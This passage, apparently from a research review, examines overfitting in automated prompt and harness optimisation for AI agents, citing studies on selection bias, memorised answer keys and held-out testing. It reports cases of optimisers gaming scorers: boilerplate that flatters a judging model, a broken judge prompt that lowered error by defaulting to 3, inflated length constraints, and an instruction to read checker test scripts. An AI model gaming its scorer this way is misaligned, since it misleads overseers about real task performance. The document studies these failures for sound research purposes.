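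Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, tightened the bound for small datasets by first telling the language model what the prompt was for. A question about hate speech is more likely after a sentence that introduces a hate-speech task than after nothing. They used ProTeGi to search for prompts that made the bound itself as low as possible, with between 150 and 300 examples:

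| Aim of the search | Text given to the prior | Bound on error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest bound | None | 88.2% | 14.9% |
| Lowest bound | Description of the task | 46.8% | 11.2% |
| Highest accuracy | Description of the task | 163% | 14.1% |

The prompt in the second row was "Is this hate speech?" The search that optimised only accuracy produced a long question listing race, religion and other characteristics. This question did better on the search examples but not on the test examples. The test errors have overlapping confidence intervals, so it isn't clear that a preference for likely prompts improves accuracy. Madras and colleagues acknowledge that a bound of 46.8% may still be too high to be useful.

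For an agent with 89 tasks, even this four-word prompt would need a margin of about 34 points under the simple formula. A language model that hasn't seen particular tasks assigns a low probability to names and figures copied from them, so a prompt made of such text would need a larger margin, as it should.

These guarantees depend on three assumptions that agent benchmarks may not satisfy. The tasks must be independent samples of the work that matters, but many AppWorld tasks share a template. The prior must not depend on the tasks used to measure the error. Madras and colleagues also tried learning the prior from data, and their theorem for that case counts only the remaining examples. Finally, the model must not have seen the data in training, as Akinwande and colleagues point out about their image model.

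### When each score shapes the next candidate

An optimiser that uses each score to write the next candidate can overfit much faster than one that tests a fixed list. According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019), the error for k fixed candidates tested on n examples grows roughly as √(ln k / n), while a simple adaptive strategy can raise it to √(k / n).

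*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a way to raise a score through selection alone in a competition with hidden yes-or-no answers. An entrant submits many random lists of answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them on each question. The vote combines the lists' small advantages, so it can score well above 50% on those questions, although it would still be right only half the time on new ones.

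Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how ordinary analysis can produce the same result. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples with random labels and 10,000 random features. They kept the features that seemed related to the label in both sets and combined the 500 strongest. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on the holdout examples, though no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. Merging sentences from several prompts that scored well by chance carries a similar risk, although the effects of sentences don't add up as neatly as those of features.

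Blum and Hardt's solution, the Ladder, limits what each score reveals. It keeps a record of the best score so far and treats each new submission as follows:

1. Score the submission on the hidden data.
2. If it beats the record by more than a fixed step, publish the new score, rounded to a multiple of that step, and make it the record.
3. Otherwise, publish the old record again.

With a step of five points, the record can improve at most about 20 times, however many submissions there are. The published history therefore takes few bits to describe, so the description-length argument gives a bound on the error even when entrants adapt to the scores.

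A second version of the Ladder sets the step automatically, based on how often one submission gets a question right and the other gets it wrong. If two prompts had different outcomes on 20% of 89 tasks, the new one would have to solve at least five more tasks than the old one to count as an improvement. This is a sensible precaution, but the Ladder's formal guarantee, which applies to the fixed-step version, is useless with only 89 tasks because it allows an error of nearly 80 points for 20 candidates and ten-point steps.

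Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout, Thresholdout, compares a candidate's score on the training data with its score on the holdout data. If the two are close, it returns the training score, which reveals nothing about the holdout data except that the scores were close. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and uses up one unit of a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops returning scores. The noise ensures that no single holdout example has much effect on the scores it returns. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false result.

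For prompt optimisation, the search tasks would be the training data and the validation tasks the holdout data. Dwork and colleagues used a threshold of four points, which works with 10,000 examples in each set. With 45 search tasks and 44 validation tasks, a prompt with a true success rate of 60% on both sets would get scores that differ by more than four points about 70% of the time, by luck alone. These chance differences would soon use up the budget, even without any overfitting.

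### Why reuse did little harm on ImageNet and Kaggle

In practice, researchers have reused large test sets for years with little harm. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) describes new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, built by repeating the original collection process. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the models stayed in almost the same order. Each point gained on the original test set corresponded to a gain on the new one of 1.1 points for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old images, later models should have gained less on the new images than on the old. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy probably fell because the new images were slightly harder.

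*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) covers 120 Kaggle competitions. Entrants could see their scores on a public part of the test data throughout, while a private part decided the final ranking. Even among the top submissions, the two scores usually differed by about a point or less. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reports more mixed results. About 40% of automatic searches over a learning algorithm's settings showed this kind of overfitting.

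One reason for the good results is that different models make similar mistakes. Mania and colleagues found that pairs of ImageNet models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. That corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.6, enough to cut the inflation from selection by more than a third. Another reason, Blum and Hardt suggest, is that researchers who only check whether a new model clearly beats the old one are in effect using the Ladder.

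### Does the reassurance apply to agents?

The biggest difference is the number of tasks. Mania and colleagues calculate that ImageNet's 50,000 validation images are enough to score 257,397 fixed models to within one point, with 95% confidence. On 89 agent tasks, a single prompt with a true success rate of 60% has about a 5% chance of scoring more than ten points above or below that rate. Based on the accuracy competitions they studied, Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against overfitting from test set reuse. They treated one competition as an outlier because its public and private scores differed substantially. Its public test set had 90 examples, which is a normal size for an agent benchmark.

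Agent scores are also noisier, because an agent's rollouts on the same task vary, while an image classifier normally gives the same answer each time it sees the same picture. This variation makes candidates' errors less correlated, so picking the highest-scoring candidate inflates the score more by chance.

Agent benchmarks get less adaptive reuse than the busiest Kaggle competitions, because prompt searches usually try tens of candidates and those competitions had tens of thousands of submissions. Hu and Tang found that the gains from later edits in a search were overstated by less than would be expected if each edit had been tested on fresh questions. This is probably because the current prompt already has a lucky score, which makes it harder to beat. When the proposer model never reads the validation tasks, the main danger is probably ordinary selection on too few tasks rather than exploitation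 of past scores.

The evidence from Kaggle is little reassurance about search tasks, because the proposer model reads their content. Kaggle entrants saw the test questions but not the answers, and learned only one overall score per submission. A proposer model that reads transcripts can copy details of particular tasks, sometimes including answers, into the prompt.

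## What does an overfitted prompt contain?

GEPA encourages its proposer model to copy facts from transcripts into the prompt. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) found that nearly half of a prompt GEPA had produced was memorised questions and answers. They tested whether this material had raised the score.

### A research agent and its reward

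The agent answers factual questions by searching a fixed collection of news articles and writing a report with citations. It has two prompts, one for an orchestrator that plans the work and writes the report, and one for a researcher that runs the searches. GPT-5.4 was the target model and GPT-5.5 the proposer model.

Each report gets a score between 0 and 1:

$$R=\text{gate}\times\big(0.25\,\text{link}+0.30\,\text{relevance}+0.30\,\text{support}+0.15\,\text{numbering}\big)$$

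The gate is 1 if the report gives the correct answer and 0 if it doesn't, so a report with a wrong answer scores zero however good its citations are. Programs check whether the cited links exist in the collection and whether the citations have the right numbers. Judging models assess whether each cited page is relevant to the claim and whether it supports the claim, and these two assessments carry 60% of the weight. A judging model also determines whether a nearly correct answer passes the gate.

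Lumer and colleagues used 24 search tasks, 24 validation tasks and 500 test tasks, with no topic in more than one set. They ran the whole search three times with different random seeds:

| Run | Gain on 24 validation tasks | Gain on 500 test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.202 | 0.079 |
| 2 | 0.290 | 0.130 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.112 |
| Average | 0.213 | 0.107 |

All three test gains are too large to be luck. In the first run, the test score rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a gain of 0.079 (95% confidence interval 0.051 to 0.107). The agent did better on 287 tasks, worse on 147 and the same on 66. But the validation gain in that run was about 2.6 times the test gain, so reporting it would have overstated the improvement.

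### Nearly half the winning prompt was an answer key

During the first run, the two prompts grew from 1,069 words to 3,611. The additions include sections called "Known Benchmark Facts" and "Known Prior Research Hints", which list questions from the search tasks with answers and source URLs. The answers include the number of languages for one model, the name of a company's product and the date of a central bank's policy. Several of these answers don't match the benchmark's.

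This material makes up 52% of the orchestrator's prompt and 39% of the researcher's, or 48% of the two together. It first appeared in the earliest rewrite that GEPA accepted. The prompts also gained general rules, such as putting the answer first, making one claim per citation and checking that a page supports the claim before citing it.

Across the seven versions in this run, the share of memorised text and the validation score rose together, with a correlation of 0.83. GEPA added general rules in the same series of rewrites, so the correlation can't show whether the memorised answers raised the score.

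### Did the memorised answers raise the score?

To find out, Lumer and colleagues ran the starting prompt and the winning prompt on the 24 search questions, where an answer key should help most. They also wrote 96 new questions on the same topics. The winning prompt contained answers for six of the 12 search topics.

| Questions | Number | Starting score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search questions, topics with memorised answers | 12 | 0.606 | 0.089 |
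| Search questions, other topics | 12 | 0.783 | 0.090 |
| New questions, topics with memorised answers | 48 | 0.559 | 0.071 |
| New questions, other search topics | 48 | 0.627 | 0.154 |
| Test questions | 500 | 0.702 | 0.079 |

On the search questions, the gain was the same whether or not the prompt contained answers on a question's topic, and it was close to the gain on the test questions. Lumer and colleagues conclude that the answers in the prompt did not raise the scores. They attribute the inflated validation gain to selection, because GEPA picked the best of several candidates using only 24 tasks and noisy judging models.

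The case for selection is good, though the best evidence is how the tasks were divided, not this experiment. The validation tasks covered different topics from the search tasks, so memorised answers could not directly help with them. Selection could also produce a gap of roughly the right size. By the best-of-N calculation, picking among six equally good rewrites on 24 tasks like these would inflate the gain by about 0.06 on average, which is half the gap in the first run. Ordinary luck could account for the rest. Lumer and colleagues also argue that the gap, which varied from about 0.03 to 0.16 between runs, is too unstable to come from memorisation. This argument is weaker, because each run produced a different prompt, and the prompts may contain different amounts of memorised material.

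The claim that the answers did not raise the score is less certain, because each question had only one rollout per prompt. On the test tasks, the change in score from one prompt to the other had a standard deviation of about 0.32. If the search questions vary as much, the 95% interval for the gain on all 24 runs from about −0.04 to 0.22, which includes both no gain and the full 0.202. Comparing 12 questions with 12 others is even less precise. The difference between 0.071 and 0.154 on the new questions could also be due to chance, so there is no good evidence that the answer key did harm either.

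Also, the answer key could have corrected at most two answers, because the agent already got 22 of the 24 search questions right with the starting prompt. An agent that couldn't look up the facts, or often failed to find them, might have gained much more from the same text.

### The rules that carried over

On a sample of 200 test tasks, the winning prompt improved all three main measures of citation quality. Scores rose from 0.827 to 0.913 for working links, from 0.804 to 0.898 for relevance, and from 0.527 to 0.622 for factual support. The share of correct answers rose less, from 0.895 to 0.925. The general rules are the obvious explanation for the citation gains, since they concern how to cite.

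Lumer and colleagues tested this by removing the answer key from the winning prompt, along with two examples that contained answers, and keeping the rules. These are the results on 100 test tasks:

| Comparison | Difference in score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only, against the starting prompt | +0.047 | −0.011 to 0.106 |
| Full winning prompt, against rules only | +0.036 | −0.021 to 0.096 |
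| Full winning prompt, against the starting prompt | +0.083 | 0.019 to 0.148 |

The rules alone recovered about 57% of the gain, but the intervals are so wide that the shortened prompt may be no better than the starting prompt, or as good as the full one. The second row is weak evidence that some of the deleted material was useful. Lumer and colleagues call the shortened prompt a hand-written recipe, but its rules came from GEPA's search, so the experiment doesn't show that a person could have written them without it.

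Another experiment varied the feedback that the proposer model reads. Normally this feedback gives the result for each part of the score and the judging models' reasons for marking down the weakest citations. In one variation, the proposer model received only a single overall number. Lumer and colleagues ran each setting twice and scored the resulting prompts on 120 test tasks. On average, the score rose by 0.075 with the detailed feedback and fell by 0.021 with the single number.

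When the feedback was a single number, one run accepted no rewrites, and the other raised the validation score but lowered the test score. The negative average therefore comes from one prompt, which is too little evidence that such feedback generally does harm. A drop is still unsurprising, because a score alone doesn't show which fault to fix. More careful scoring was no substitute for feedback that identifies the fault. The average gain was 0.059 when the judging models scored every report three times.

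### Narrow rules that pile up

An overfitted prompt may contain no answers at all, only rules that apply to very few tasks. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, give an example from a task about counting objects. A broad rule tells the model to list every item before counting. A narrow one tells it to count tomatoes as vegetables, which helps only when the question mentions tomatoes. They combine length and narrowness in one measure:

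$$I(p)=|p|\,\big(1-\bar{s}(p)\big)$$

Here |p| is the number of tokens in the prompt, and s̄(p) is the average share of tasks its rules apply to. A 400-token prompt whose rules apply to 25% of the tasks has a value of 300, while a 100-token prompt whose rules apply to 90% has a value of 10. Nobody can measure s̄(p) directly, so the optimiser, also called TextReg, relies on a language model's judgement.

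TextReg adds three steps to a TextGrad-style loop of critiques and rewrites. First, a model classifies each critique as a general rule, a patch for one case or a matter of style, and keeps only the general rules. Its input also includes a list of earlier rules with a count of how often each has come up, because advice that recurs is more likely to be general. Second, after each rewrite, TextReg checks whether the prompt has grown by more than 20%, and a model judges whether the rules have become narrower. If either is true, another model writes instructions for shortening the prompt or broadening its rules. Third, the proposer model follows these instructions along with the new critiques. If the two conflict, it prioritises fixing errors on the task.

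Fu and colleagues optimised prompts on two kinds of puzzle with three objects, using Qwen2.5-7B as the target model. One kind asks for the order of the objects, and the other asks who holds what after a series of swaps. They then tested the prompts on puzzles with five and seven objects, using four other small models. This table shows average accuracy in per cent:

| | Order, 5 objects | Order, 7 objects | Swaps, 5 objects | Swaps, 7 objects |
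|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step prompt | 55.2 | 49.3 | 56.5 | 52.0 |
| TextGrad | 49.8 | 46.1 | 59.4 | 57.7 |
| TextGrad with a length penalty | 54.8 | 48.5 | 60.2 | 58.6 |
| TextGrad with about as many model calls as TextReg | 54.9 | 50.1 | 63.0 | 63.6 |
| TextReg | 56.9 | 51.5 | 68.4 | 64.1 |

On the ordering puzzles, TextGrad's prompts did worse than the plain prompt. On new three-object swap puzzles with the original target model, TextGrad raised accuracy from 84.5% to 89.8%, while TextReg raised it to only 86.0%, so an ordinary test set of these puzzles would have favoured TextGrad. TextReg was less accurate than TextGrad on puzzles like those in the search but more accurate on harder ones.

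However, much of TextReg's lead came from extra computation. Its lead over ordinary TextGrad averaged 7 points, but fell to 2.3 when TextGrad got about the same number of calls to the proposer model. The lead was also larger when the prompt was optimised on one model and used on another. On seven-object swaps with Llama-3-8B, TextReg led by 10.3 points when the search had used Qwen2.5-7B, but by 3.2 points when it had used Llama-3-8B itself. The tests were puzzles answered in a single response, so the results are only indirect evidence about agents.

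TextGrad's prompt grew from 41 tokens to 246 after three steps and 351 after twelve, while accuracy on the seven-object puzzles, averaged over two of the test models, rose from 42.0% to 43.0% and then fell to 39.8%. TextReg's final prompt had 160 tokens and scored 47.0%. Length doesn't fully explain the difference, because another optimiser, REVOLVE, ended with a shorter prompt than TextReg's, at 131 tokens, but scored 43.9%. The length penalty also helped TextGrad less than TextReg's combination of steps did. In the research-agent study, GEPA's two longest candidates scored lower on the validation tasks than the one it chose, so validation can limit prompt growth to some extent.

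A prompt with narrow rules can still raise test scores. Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, used ProTeGi to optimise prompts for answering Swiss law exams. One resulting prompt tells the model that if a case points to defamation under a particular article of the criminal code, it shouldn't discuss two other articles unless asked. The researchers interpret such rules as memorised from single cases. Yet the prompt raised Qwen3-235B's score on 2,541 test questions by 6.0 points.

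### Wording that suits the scorer

A prompt can also exploit a weakness in the scorer. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an agent that had to find faulty clauses in contracts and explain what was wrong with them. A judging model compared its explanations with those of human reviewers. The optimiser changed the prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed passage full of terms the judging model favoured. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no more precise at finding faulty clauses.

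The compliance test sets in this report had fewer than 20 cases each, and every score comes from a single run. But repeating a run usually changed the result by one case at most, so chance is unlikely to explain a rise of 57 points. Testing on new contracts would not have exposed the problem, because the same judging model would score the fixed passage highly there too. Unseen tasks can expose a prompt that is overfitted to particular tasks, but detecting one that is overfitted to the scorer requires a different scorer or a separate measure such as precision.

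Faults in the scoring program can have the same effect. In another of Wahi's cases, the optimiser was improving the prompt of a judging model that rated code from 1 to 5. It replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder, and the judging model stopped giving ratings in a form the scoring program could read, so the program filled in a 3 every time. Because 3 was close to the average reference rating, the mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the optimiser selected the broken prompt.

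Re-scoring with a second judging model partly checks whether a prompt merely suits the original judging models. Lumer and colleagues re-scored 12 test tasks with Claude Opus 4.8, which comes from a different company from their original judging models. The gain was 0.129, compared with 0.069 under the original scoring, so there was no sign of this kind of overfitting.

Elganayni and colleagues made a much larger comparison. Averaged over four target models, prompts optimised with a lenient judging model gained 5.7 points when that model scored the answers and 6.7 when a stricter one did. Prompts optimised with the strict model gained 4.2 points under strict scoring but only 3.1 under lenient scoring. Most of the improvement therefore appeared whichever model did the scoring. The two judging models could still share a bias, such as scoring longer answers higher. The researchers read the ten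 answers whose scores had risen most and found them more detailed and legally plausible than before, but all ten were also longer.

Scorers that are ordinary programs can shape prompts too. *PrefPO* includes tests on 148 requests with conditions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of sentences. TextGrad rewrote one request for at least 50 sentences to ask for exactly 65. The extra 15 sentences let the model miscount and still meet the original condition, but every answer must now be a length that the user never asked for.

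A judging model flagged such changes in 86% of TextGrad's prompts and 37% of those from PrefPO, an optimiser that rewrites whichever of two prompts produces the worse output. The judging model also flagged 12.8% of the original, unoptimised prompts, and no one checked its decisions, so the difference between the optimisers is more informative than either percentage. TextGrad's extra changes brought little benefit. The prompted model met every condition in all 20 attempts on 84.5% of the requests with TextGrad's prompts and 82.4% with PrefPO's. On average, TextGrad's prompts were 14.7 times as long as the originals, and PrefPO's were 4.7 times as long.

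### What reading the prompt can reveal

The post *paper prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* argues that any strategy GEPA learns has to appear in the prompt, so an optimiser that learns to raise its score by cheating will write instructions to cheat, probably in plain English. MATS, an AI safety research programme, describes tests of this idea on tasks with exploitable scoring rules. The optimised prompts described the exploits clearly, and deleting those passages reduced the unwanted behaviour while keeping the legitimate gains. Irrelevant instructions made the prompts harder to interpret, which is another reason to keep prompts short.

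Reading a prompt is less useful for explaining its score. The research agent's inflated validation gain more likely came from selection on 24 tasks than from the answer key in its prompt, and deleting the answer key would not have made the figure of 0.202 any more accurate. A reader would notice the answer key and might well blame it. Selection leaves no trace in the text, because a prompt that won by luck can look just like one that won on merit.

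The wording of a rule also doesn't show where it came from. Wahi gives the example of a limit on the length of a contract. The limit might come from a professional standard, or the optimiser might have added it because three failed cases exceeded that number. The rule could read the same either way, but only one based on the standard can be trusted on new contracts. Wahi's test is to ask whether the rule would still be right if every case in the test set were replaced. Answering that takes knowledge of contract practice, which the prompt doesn't supply.

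Wahi argues in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) that a small change in a prompt's text can alter a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to foresee, so an instruction's effect may be unclear even when its meaning is clear. The reliable way to find out what a passage does is to remove it and run the agent again on new tasks. Lumer and colleagues tested the answer key this way, but 100 tasks were too few to tell whether it mattered. Halving the uncertainty would take about 400 tasks.

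## Do the gains hold on tasks the optimiser never saw?

An optimised agent may keep most of its gain on new tasks or lose all of it. The research agent with an answer key in its prompt kept about half of its validation gain on new topics. The strength of such evidence depends on how much the test tasks differ from those that guided the search.

### How far away are the new tasks?

Researchers can test an optimised prompt at four distances, listed here from the least to the most demanding:

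| Tested on | What a gain there rules out | What could still explain the gain |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks from the same benchmark | Copied answers, and luck in choosing the winner | Habits that suit the benchmark's tools, tests or templates |
| New topics, users or code repositories in the same benchmark | Facts about one subject, person or codebase | The same tools and scorer |
| Another benchmark | A fit to one set of tools and one scorer | Quirks of the target model |
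| Another target model | A fit to one model's quirks | Depends on which tasks the new model attempts |

However much the test tasks differ from the search tasks, there must be enough of them to tell a gain from luck. Testing the prompt on a second model doesn't show whether it works on new tasks, because a prompt full of answers to the search tasks may help that model on them too. The strictest test therefore changes both the model and the tasks.

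### Terminal-Bench: too few tasks to tell

Wang and colleagues, who mainly asked whether the same budget would be better spent on extra attempts, also tested an optimiser on tasks it had not seen. The optimiser, Agentic Harness Engineering, rewrites the prompt, tools, memory and control code. They turned off the part of it that looks for existing harnesses tuned to the benchmark, because those might already fit the test tasks. The search used 45 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, another 10 served to choose the winner, and 34 remained for the test. These are the test scores, averaged over two runs:

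| Target model | Starting harness | Optimised harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.3% | 64.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 53.0% |
| Average | 63.2% | 63.2% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the optimiser tends to overfit severely. The result fits that explanation, but also a modest real gain. Two runs on 34 tasks make 68 rollouts, so each of the two changes in the table amounts to about one rollout. If half of the variation in outcomes comes from differences in task difficulty, which affect both harnesses equally, the 95% interval is about 12 points either way for one model and 7 points for the average of the three. Confirming a two-point gain would take about 2,300 rollouts with each harness.

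Two points is roughly what the optimiser gained when it searched and scored on all 89 tasks. Average pass@1 rose from 67.6% to 69.7%, which is about one standard error under the same assumption, so there was little gain to lose. The choice of winner was also unreliable, because with 10 validation tasks a single task moves the score by 10 points.

*Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2026) tested whether an agent can be optimised a second time when new tasks arrive. It compared GEPA, Meta-Harness and RELAI-VCL, with GPT-5.5 as the target model. RELAI-VCL performed best, but all three researchers work for RELAI, the company that sells it.

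Each optimiser had 200 rollouts to improve the same starting agent on 12 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. The researchers then added 10 new hard tasks with a longer time limit and scored the agents on all 22. Finally, each optimiser had another 200 rollouts to search on the full set. Every score comes from two rollouts per task, so the published percentages correspond to these numbers of successes:

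| | 12 search tasks | All 22 tasks | The 10 new tasks alone | All 22, after the second search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 15 of 24 | 25 of 44 | 10 of 20 | |
| GEPA | 17 of 24 | 24 of 44 | 7 of 20 | 32 of 44 |
| Meta-Harness | 16 of 24 | 30 of 44 | 14 of 20 | 26 of 44 |
| RELAI-VCL | 19 of 24 | 32 of 44 | 13 of 20 | 34 of 44 |

The figures for the new tasks are the second column minus the first. This assumes that the researchers reused the rollouts on the first 12 tasks, and their reported figure of 65% for RELAI-VCL on the new tasks is consistent with that assumption.

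According to the paper, GEPA's agent scored below the unoptimised agent in the transfer test. The difference was one success in 44 rollouts, and most of those rollouts were on tasks GEPA had used in its search. On the new tasks alone, GEPA's agent had three fewer successes than the unoptimised agent, which could still be luck.

GEPA's prompt is better evidence of overfitting than its score. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 in the first search and to 195 in the second. The 103-line version has three lessons named after particular tasks, with exact file paths and error messages. One explains where to put a web page so that the test for that task finds it. This doesn't help with a new task about assembling proteins. The second search kept these lessons and added two more.

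RELAI-VCL rejects any edit that makes the agent fail tasks it could already do, and the researchers link its success to this rule. But they did not test RELAI-VCL without the rule. RELAI-VCL could also edit tools and control code, while GEPA could edit only the prompt. Meta-Harness has no such rule and did just as well on the new tasks.

Meta-Harness did worse after the second search because every new candidate was worse than the existing harness, but the study replaced the old harness with one of them anyway. Keeping the old harness would have left the score at 30 of 44. The second search used all 22 tasks, so the last column contains no unseen tasks.

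RELAI-VCL's edits show why new tasks from the same benchmark are a limited test. One instruction tells the agent to inspect any test scripts it can find, to learn what the checker tests. This could raise scores across Terminal-Bench, but many real jobs have no test script to read.

### New users, repositories and subjects

The best evidence that gains can carry over comes from *AutoSaddler*, whose optimiser edits prompts, tools and control code. Its largest test used GAIA2, a benchmark in which the agent is an assistant on a simulated smartphone. The search used one fictional person's phone, the validation tasks used another's, and the 300 test tasks used those of three more people. For SWE-bench Pro, a set of issues from large software projects, the search, validation and test tasks came from different code repositories. Terminal-Bench has no natural groups, so the researchers divided it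 at random. Each test score is the average of three runs with Claude Opus 4.6:

| | GAIA2, 300 tasks | SWE-bench Pro, 237 tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.0, 40 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 53.0% | 37.3% | 40.0% |
| GEPA | 54.6% | 42.5% | 42.5% |
| Meta-Harness | 53.2% | 35.3% | 43.3% |
| AutoSaddler | 62.0% | 46.9% | 50.0% |

AutoSaddler's first two gains were measured on enough tasks to be convincing. The third amounts to four tasks out of 40, and AutoSaddler finished only one task ahead of the hand-built Terminus-KIRA. GEPA, which changed only the prompt, gained between 1.6 and 5.2 points. AutoSaddler's developers made these comparisons themselves and had to adapt both competitors to some of the benchmarks.

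The SWE-bench Pro gain varied widely between projects. AutoSaddler had searched on issues from a web browser written in Python. On Ansible, another Python project, the score rose from 40.6% to 58.0%, compared with 31.0% to 36.5% on a Go project and 41.1% to 43.5% on a TypeScript project. There was one test repository per language, so other differences between the projects could explain the gap. But the study of harnesses for eight programming languages found that the most common faults vary by language, so one would expect a smaller gain in a new language.

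Validation scores can overstate improvement even when the validation and test tasks are split at random. On Terminal-Bench, AutoSaddler's score rose by 21 points on the 19 validation tasks, from 52.6% to 73.7%, but by 10 points on the test tasks.

When the search was rerun without using the validation tasks to filter edits, the score on the phone with the most test tasks (112) fell from 60.7% to 50.0%, slightly below the starting harness's 51.5%. A second complete run of the normal method scored 58.6%, so the drop is probably larger than the usual variation between searches. Unlike most validation sets, this one involves a different person from the search tasks, so an edit has to help someone new before AutoSaddler selects it.

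Without both the validation filter and the step in which a model reviews each edit's effects, the search kept an edit that forced the agent to use a new messaging tool. The agent then failed 22% of the validation tasks that the starting harness had solved, up from 8%. Edits to wording (prompts, tool descriptions and reminders) were more likely than edits to code to cause such damage. On the search tasks, wording edits fixed 58% of failures but broke 17% of the tasks that had been passing, while code edits fixed 55% and broke 8%. An optimiser that can change only the prompt may therefore need validation tasks more than one that can also change code.

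*HarnessCompass* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) tries to prevent overfitting at an earlier stage, by restricting what an edit may contain. Its optimiser rejects any edit that mentions a particular task or test, and any code that runs only when words from particular tasks appear. A new rule must state when it applies, in terms the agent can check on an unseen task. These restrictions would have blocked GEPA's named lessons, but they can't block a general-sounding rule that was selected because it scored well by luck.

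HarnessCompass raised GPT-5.4's pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified, another set of software issues, from 54% to 66% in five rounds. It accepts a new harness if the score on the search tasks goes up, and the 12-point gain seems to have been measured on those same tasks. The paper reports that the harness also helps on held-out tasks and with other models, which matters more for judging whether the restrictions work.

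Lee and colleagues used Meta-Harness to search for a harness that classifies text into legal charges, diseases and chemical ingredients. They then tested the winning harness on nine other datasets, including product reviews, news and bank customers' questions. It averaged 73.1%, compared with 70.2% for the hand-designed harness ACE and 67.0% for the model with no examples. Its lead over ACE was 2.9 points, down from 7.7 on the three original datasets.

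The average combines very different results. The harness beat ACE by about 12 points on each of two datasets and lost to it by 7 on another. It also learns from labelled examples of each new dataset, so the test shows that its way of choosing and presenting examples carries over. Classifying text takes a single response, so this is only indirect evidence about agents.

### New target models

AutoSaddler tested the harness it had optimised with Opus on a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, using the same 300 GAIA2 test tasks. The score rose from 30.0% to 35.6%, a gain of 5.6 points, which is about 60% of the gain with Opus. The harness had been optimised without Haiku or the people in the test tasks. GEPA's prompt raised Haiku's score by 1.4 points, and Meta-Harness's harness raised it by 0.2.

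Lee and colleagues' mathematics harness was evidently not tailored to the model used to choose it. Compared with no retrieval, it raised that model's score by 3.0 points and the other four models' scores by about 5.1 points on average. However, most of the benefit came from retrieval itself.

### Keeping the test tasks out of reach

Most of these studies rely on the researchers to keep the optimiser away from the test tasks. Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, built a system that enforces the separation, and their procedure is a good model for other studies. A coding agent acts as the optimiser. It receives a simple starting harness, called the seed, and may change any of it except a few protected files. What it can learn depends on the set of tasks:

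- For the search tasks, it can see the tasks, the result of each one and the full transcripts.
- For the validation tasks, it gets only the average score.
- For the test tasks, it gets nothing. They sit on a separate server, which scores one harness after the optimiser has made its final choice.

The optimiser works in a sealed environment, and every model call passes through a gateway that checks which model is being called and how much budget remains. The budget allows four full passes through the search tasks and four through the validation tasks, and it also limits evaluation calls and the target model's tokens. The median run used 82% of its passes. The optimiser's own tokens have no limit, so two runs with the same evaluation budget can differ greatly in cost.

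The result is a normalised gain, the share of the possible improvement that the optimiser achieved:

$$g=\frac{J(H^{+})-J(H_0)}{1-J(H_0)}$$

J is the expected score on the test tasks, H₀ is the seed and H⁺ is the harness that the optimiser selected. On OfficeQA, a set of questions about documents, the seed scored 34.1%. A gain of 0.63 closes 63% of the gap between that score and 100%, which raises the score to about 76%.

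Ursekar and colleagues tested five models as optimisers: two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5), two from OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra) and Moonshot's Kimi K3. Each worked through two coding harnesses, making ten combinations, and each combination ran twice on each of four benchmarks. Further runs with other coding harnesses and older models brought the total to 111. The table covers the ten main combinations:

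| Benchmark | Seed's score | Lowest gain | Median gain | Highest gain | Noise band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA | 34.1% | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.045 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (research in a fixed collection) | 46.2% | −0.03 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.066 |
| Terminal-Bench | 24.1% | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.054 |
| GAIA (questions for a general assistant) | 0% | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.035 |

The gains on tasks the optimisers could not see are large, but the seeds were easy to beat. Ursekar and colleagues deliberately left them untuned, and the GAIA seed didn't work at all, so the gain on GAIA comes from building an agent almost from nothing.

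The noise band is meant to show which differences are too small to take seriously. The researchers set it by scoring the same harness twice on the same tasks and taking the median difference, adjusted for the number of attempts. Two scores for an identical harness would therefore differ by more than the band about half the time. A conventional 95% threshold would be nearly three times as wide. The researchers call the band a rough guide and sort the optimisers into tiers, which is as much as the data can support.

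In most runs, the chosen harness's test score was lower than the best validation score from that run. Selecting harnesses by validation score would produce this gap, but so would harder test tasks, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

Newer models were generally better optimisers. Over five successive GPT releases, the gain on OfficeQA rose from 0.03 to 0.49. Optimisers that tried changing more parts of the harness gained more on all four benchmarks, although they also made more changes overall.

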